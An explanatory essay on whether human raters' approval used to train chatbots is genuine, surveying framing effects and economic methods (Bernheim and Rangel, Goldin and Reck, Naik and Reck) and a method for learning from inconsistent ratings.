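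### Is there any approval behind the frames?

The test seems to assume that a rater has a real opinion of an answer, which framing can distort. The psychologist Paul Slovic is known for work on the opposing idea that people construct preferences when asked to choose. If so, there may be no approval free of framing to measure. This objection applies to more people than the problem of non-attitudes does, because it includes those who care about the outcome.

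The economist Robert Sugden makes a similar argument against economists who try to recover people's true preferences from inconsistent choices (set out in Thoma 2021, *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*). Sugden thinks these economists picture an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. He objects that this agent explains nothing. If customers in a cafeteria choose whichever snack is at eye level, the psychology of attention explains their choices equally well whichever snack that is, so we can explain them without treating one choice as rational and the other as a distortion.

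Sugden also doubts that perfect reasoning would remove the effect. Suppose one snack is healthy and tasty but expensive, another is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third is cheap and healthy but bland. A customer may care about health, taste and cost without having exact weights for them. Even a perfect reasoner with those desires might choose based on how the snacks are displayed. Similarly, a rater might prefer a thorough answer in the morning and a brief one in the afternoon, and neither choice would reveal her true opinion.

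Thoma agrees with much of this. If true preferences are actual mental states, it is unrealistic to think that everyone who chooses inconsistently has a consistent set. If they are what a person would want under ideal conditions, they may not be that person's own. Someone who knew everything might not want to read, but we can't infer from that whether reading is good for the person now.

Thoma's solution starts from people's desires about particular features, such as taste and cost, instead of their overall preferences. People combine these desires when they choose, and they can make mistakes by their own standards. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth may reject a mince pie because he doesn't know that it contains no meat. When a person's choices conflict and there is no clear evidence of such a mistake, Thoma would respect both choices and accept that neither option is definitely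 better for the person. But if a customer never chooses liquorice over another snack, wherever the liquorice is displayed, that suggests the other snack serves the customer's desires better. Thoma uses this to defend Bernheim and Rangel's method of ranking options.

This reply defends a modest version of the test. A rater who wants users to get safe, clear and considerate advice has reason to reject 8 grams however she balances those aims, so her approval should fall in every frame. If her choice between a thorough and a brief answer changes with the frame, and there is no evidence that she misunderstood either one, the tester can conclude only that her desires don't settle which one she should choose, not that framing has hidden her true opinion.

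Like the stability standard, Thoma's approach can accept a bias that appears in every frame, unless the tester finds evidence that the bias rests on a mistake. It also takes people's basic desires as given, so it offers no protection against a manipulator who has changed them.

### A definition, a necessary condition or evidence?

Passing the test is neither sufficient nor necessary for approval to be genuine. It isn't sufficient because the manipulated rater, and Othello in his own way, can respond well to reasons as they see them. It isn't necessary because the rater who trusts the regulator and the rater who responds to variable names both fail, even though they have good reasons for their approval. The rater who misses hidden defects is a different case, because her approval may be genuine but a poor guide to quality.

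A weaker requirement is more plausible. If a rater would still approve an answer whatever defects she recognised in it, her approval is not a response to its quality. Genuine approval therefore requires some sensitivity to defects, but she doesn't have to notice every error or ignore every framing feature. People can approve of something for a good reason and also be a little too impressed by its style.

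Passing the full test is fallible evidence that approval is genuine. How much a pass should count depends on how often approval that isn't genuine would also pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a company's raters give genuine approval and 80% of those raters pass. If only 20% of the others pass, a rater who passes has an 80% chance of giving genuine approval (0.40 out of 0.50). If 60% of the others pass, the chance is only 57% (0.40 out of 0.70), compared with 50% before the test.

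A tester can make a pass more informative by using more demanding altered versions, such as a full solution compared with a hint, or a failed installation whose log shows no errors. These would reveal misunderstandings and blind spots that simpler versions miss. To find out whether a rater's values are her own, the tester would have to investigate how she came to hold them.

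## What should be done with approval that fails?

A developer whose raters fail the test can correct the ratings, collect new ones, or do without ratings. The best choice depends on why the raters failed.

Correcting the ratings won't help if raters missed a reason. When raters give the same mark to painkiller answers recommending 4 grams and 8 grams, their marks contain no information about the dose, however the developer weights or averages them. The developer has to repair the task, for example by giving raters the official dosing table and time to use it, or find raters who know the subject. Both raise the price of each rating, and neither helps with a rater who notices the wrong dose and approves anyway.

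The simplest way to reduce random error is to collect more ratings. If that costs too much, the developer can give erratic raters less weight or discard their judgments, though discarding them also loses any information they contained. The safest way to identify erratic raters is to have them judge exactly the same item more than once. A developer who looks for disagreement with the majority instead may penalise the one rater who checked a fact, such as a drug dose. Screening people before hiring them may not work, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency.

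When raters have no opinion, the developer should record that there is no settled approval. A "no preference" button helps if the developer can tell raters who are indifferent from raters who have no view, because only indifference is worth training on as a tie. However, some raters will use the button to avoid hard comparisons.

Framing is harder to deal with because the ratings mix real information with an influence that more data won't remove.

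### Correcting for a known frame

Suppose a company's rating form has one box ticked in advance. With "approve" ticked, 70% of raters approve an answer, and with "reject" ticked, 40% do. (The numbers are invented.) The company assigns the forms at random and users never see them, so the gap is clearly a framing effect. The remedies give different results:

| Remedy | Result | What it assumes | What it costs |
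|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one form as authoritative | 70% or 40% | Raters judge soundly on that form | Evidence that they judge badly on the other |
| Subtract the framing effect | 40%, starting from 70% | The other form is neutral | An experiment to measure the effect |
| Average over the forms | 55% | Raters who follow the box are evenly split | A bias towards 50% if they aren't |
| Keep only consistent raters | 57% | The box pushes nobody the opposite way | The views of 30% of raters |
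| Keep only verdicts that no form reverses | 40% approve, 30% reject, 30% undecided | A verdict that survives both forms is sound | Undecided cases |
| Ask again with both forms shown | Unknown until raters answer | Raters judge better when they see both | Another round of ratings |

Subtracting the framing effect from an approval rate requires a neutral baseline. If approval is 70% under one framing and 40% under the other, taking the 30-point difference off 70% gives 40%, so the subtraction implicitly chooses the second framing. Comparisons between two answers often have a more natural baseline, such as equal length in length-controlled rankings.

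Bernheim sets a high standard for choosing one frame as authoritative. He discusses a study in which shoppers bought less when posted prices included sales tax than when the store added it at the register. The study treated the choices made with tax-inclusive prices as the correct ones. But its own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax, so Bernheim thinks it asserted, without proof, that the other choices were mistakes. Seeing the tax on the label might have changed what shoppers cared about.

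He would accept a test of understanding as evidence. For example, $10 invested at 6% a day for 15 days grows to about $24. If someone would pay less for this investment than for a plain promise of $24 in 15 days, and also fails a test on compound interest, an analyst can disregard their valuation of the investment. Similarly, a developer could disregard ratings collected with a particular layout after showing that the layout makes raters misread the answers.

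When people are shown both versions and asked again, they often reconcile their choices, as happened in the experiments on retirement investments. Bernheim points out that showing both versions is itself a third frame, so if the new answer matches one of the earlier ones, only two frames out of three agree, and the other may still be right.

### What consistent raters reveal

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much a developer can learn even if each rater sees only one form. Assume that the ticked box pushes everyone the same way or not at all. Anyone who approves when "reject" is ticked would then also approve on the other form. Because the company assigned the forms at random, about 40% of all raters must be like this. By the same reasoning, the 30% who reject when "approve" is ticked would always reject. The remaining 30% follow the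 box. Among the consistent raters, the share who approve is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.57

The developer could keep only the ratings that go against the ticked box. With 1,000 raters on each form, that leaves 400 approvals and 300 rejections. This discards 1,300 of the 2,000 ratings, but nobody has to rate anything twice.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- What raters want doesn't depend on the frame. This is reasonable for a ticked box but doubtful for warmth, which may be part of what they approve.
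- The form a rater sees is unrelated to their views, which random assignment ensures.
- Raters who give the same verdict in both frames are expressing what they want. This fails if another bias affects both frames. If confident prose wins raters over whichever box is ticked, the 57% includes that bias.
- The frame pushes everyone the same way or not at all. If some raters always go against the ticked box, the method counts half of them as consistent approvers and half as consistent rejecters. This pulls the result towards 50%, so the true figure for consistent raters is at least 57%.

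The calculation also shows why averaging can mislead. If approval were 90% on one form and 50% on the other, the average would be 70%, and an answer that needed 75% to pass would fail. But 50% of raters would approve it on both forms and 10% would reject it on both, so 83% of the consistent raters would favour it.

None of this shows what the raters who follow the box want. In the original example, approval in the whole population is 70% if all those raters want to approve and 40% if none do. Dropping the assumption that the box pushes everyone the same way widens the range to 10% to 100%.

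The 57% comes from consistent raters, who may differ from the rest. Goldin and Reck describe two ways this can happen. Education or experience may make people resist a frame and also affect their opinions. Medically trained raters, for instance, might ignore the ticked box and also be harder to please. Or people may resist a frame only when they care enough to make the effort. If an answer's critics feel strongly and its supporters don't, the critics will change a tick they disagree with, while many supporters will leave it alone. Most of the raters who follow the box would then be mild supporters, and the true figure would be closer to 70%. In data on pension plans, Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship between employees' sensitivity to the default and whether they wanted to enrol.

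A developer can adjust for known differences between raters, such as their training. It can also change how easily the frame sways raters without changing what they want. Suppose it gives some raters more time, and their approval rates under the two frames are 68% and 52% instead of 70% and 40%. The share who always approve has risen from 40% to 52%, and the share who always reject from 30% to 32%. Of the 14% whom the extra time made consistent, 12 points approve and 2 reject. About 86% of them therefore favour the answer, compared with 57% of those who were consistent without extra time. However, if the extra time also helped raters find errors, it changed their opinions as well as their resistance to the box, and the calculation is not valid.

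### Keeping only what no frame reverses

Bernheim and Rangel avoid guessing what people want when their choices conflict. Their unambiguous choice relation, written P*, ranks one option above another only when the person's choices never contradict the ranking:

x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available

Suppose a rater always picks answer A when it is available and never picks answer D when there is an alternative. She chooses B, a thorough answer, over C, a brief one, in the morning, but chooses C over B in the afternoon. The relation ranks A first and D last but leaves the order of B and C undecided, so the developer can train on five of the six possible pairs.

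Bernheim defends the relation with a theorem. He argues that a ranking based on choices should have three properties. It should contain no cycles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. It should rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. And if someone chose an option in a setting that the analyst accepts as valid, the ranking should not place another available option above it. The theorem shows that P* is the only ranking with all three properties. The third property prevents the analyst from favoring either the morning or the afternoon.

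The drawback is that strong framing effects leave many comparisons undecided, including important ones. Suppose a rater prefers a 4-gram dose to an 8-gram dose when both answers have the same tone, but picks a confident answer giving 8 grams over a hedged answer giving 4. If tone counts as a frame, she has no unambiguous preference between the doses. The developer can recover one only by showing that the rater misread the confident answer and excluding that choice.

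Random error makes the problem worse. The word "never" in the definition means one careless click can undo a ranking, so asking more often leaves fewer comparisons decided. A developer using real ratings would need a looser rule, such as requiring a clear majority of the rater's choices in every frame. The surviving comparisons would still tend to be the easy ones, so the reward model would get little guidance on close calls.

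### Deciding without knowing which frame is right

In *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Naik and Reck (2024) offer a way to settle the undecided cases. They assume that one frame reveals what the person should choose, but that nobody knows which. A planner then weighs the frames against each other, much as a government weighs people with conflicting interests.

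Suppose the rater from the last example gives the thorough answer 9 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon, and the brief answer 6 and 5. If the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the morning marks are right, the thorough answer ranks higher, with an expected value of 6.6 (0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3) against 5.6 for the brief one.

The developer may be unable to justify any single probability. Naik and Reck show that a planner who wants to hedge against this uncertainty will judge each option by its lowest expected value across the plausible probabilities. If the chance that the morning marks are right could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, that value is 4.8 for the thorough answer and 5.3 for the brief one, so the planner would choose the brief one. More generally, a cautious planner favours options whose value varies less between frames. For a chatbot, that could mean choosing bland answers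 over ones that raters sometimes love.

Like P*, both rules follow the frames when all the frames agree, but they need more information. The marks must mean the same thing in each frame, and a rater who is generous in the morning may give a 9 to an answer no better than one that gets a 7 in the afternoon. Naik and Reck don't claim to solve this problem, which they liken to the old difficulty of comparing one person's welfare with another's. Their approach can also do little if people construct their preferences on the spot and no frame is the right one.

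### Changing the question or the raters

Developers can also change how people give their judgments. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People learned these rules, then compared pairs of short routes.

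An algorithm that learns the scoring rules from such comparisons has to assume what people are judging, such as the points each route collects or how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination does better by the first standard than by the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow one standard or the other by displaying the relevant figure, training them to calculate it, or rewording the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

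| Change | Judging by points collected | Judging by quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training people | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training people in one game and testing them in another | Clear shift | No shift |
| Rewording the question | Small shift | No statistically significant shift |

Each group had about 40 people when the researchers displayed the figure, but only nine or ten in the other experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate the quality of decisions and then learning a new game tired people out. In another version, with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to promote a third standard significantly shifted people towards judging the quality of decisions instead.

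The algorithm usually learned better scoring rules from the changed judgments, in that they led to nearly perfect play more often. But it learned worse rules from people trained to count points, even though they followed their training. Making raters fit an algorithm's assumptions therefore doesn't guarantee a better result.

It is also unclear how far this applies to chatbots. The researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules, so they could change how people expressed a preference without changing the goal. Chatbot raters have no such rules. A course that tells them to ignore confidence may change what they value, and passing the test afterwards may show only that they learned the designers' view. Rewording a question can have the same effect to a lesser degree. Asking which answer teaches a student more clarifies what "helpful" means, but the designers chose that meaning. This is reasonable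 if the raters' job is to apply a stated standard, as long as the developer doesn't present the results as what people in general prefer.

Training can also change judgments without improving them. Bernheim describes an experiment in which a course on compound interest improved people's understanding, and they reported using what they had learned. Their valuations of investments shifted in a direction that countered a common mistake. But their decisions were no better overall, because they had responded to the course's motivational rhetoric rather than its substance. A course on overconfident chatbots could similarly make raters mark down every confident answer, even when the confidence is justified. To check for this, the developer should run both halves of the test on trained and untrained raters.

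### Do the trained models improve?

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that handling inconsistent ratings differently can improve a language model. Its method, RGPO, alternates between estimating which verdict on each comparison is most likely to be right, giving reliable raters more weight, and re-estimating each rater's reliability against those verdicts. It drops comparisons that look like ties, and gives the others more weight when reliable raters agree.

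Huang and colleagues trained two small models on two datasets, using three methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 combinations, and eight of the gains were statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, it raised the win rate in 10 of the 12.

They examined one combination more closely:

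| Training data | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary handling of ratings | 35.6% |
| Without the comparisons raters felt least sure about | 36.1% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 35.8% |
| RGPO without extra weight for agreement | 37.5% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% |

Most of the gain came from using the reliability estimates to choose the verdicts and drop apparent ties. These ties rose from 12% to 29% of the comparisons in that dataset. The weighting added less, perhaps because it was mild. A comparison that split the reliable raters evenly still counted for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

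RGPO addresses random error, but it could make shared framing effects worse. It assumes that each comparison has one true verdict and infers that verdict from the raters' judgments. If most raters favour confident prose, the few who check the dose will look unreliable and lose influence. AlpacaEval, the measure of success, has a similar weakness because its judge is a language model that may share the raters' biases.

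The evidence on framing is more limited. CausalRM, the reward model that separates the features used for scoring from everything else, helped a language model solve more maths problems. That is a better measure of success because it doesn't depend on anyone's approval. But we can learn little about warmth or tone from maths problems.

Both Goldin and Reck and Naik and Reck support their methods with proofs and apply them to economic policy, but neither pair trained a language model on the results. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether using their consistency tests to filter or weight ratings would improve reward models, and how much testing would be needed to improve the data meaningfully. To compare the remedies, a developer could train copies of one chatbot on the same ratings, handling the ratings differently for each copy, and score the copies on tasks with checkable answers.
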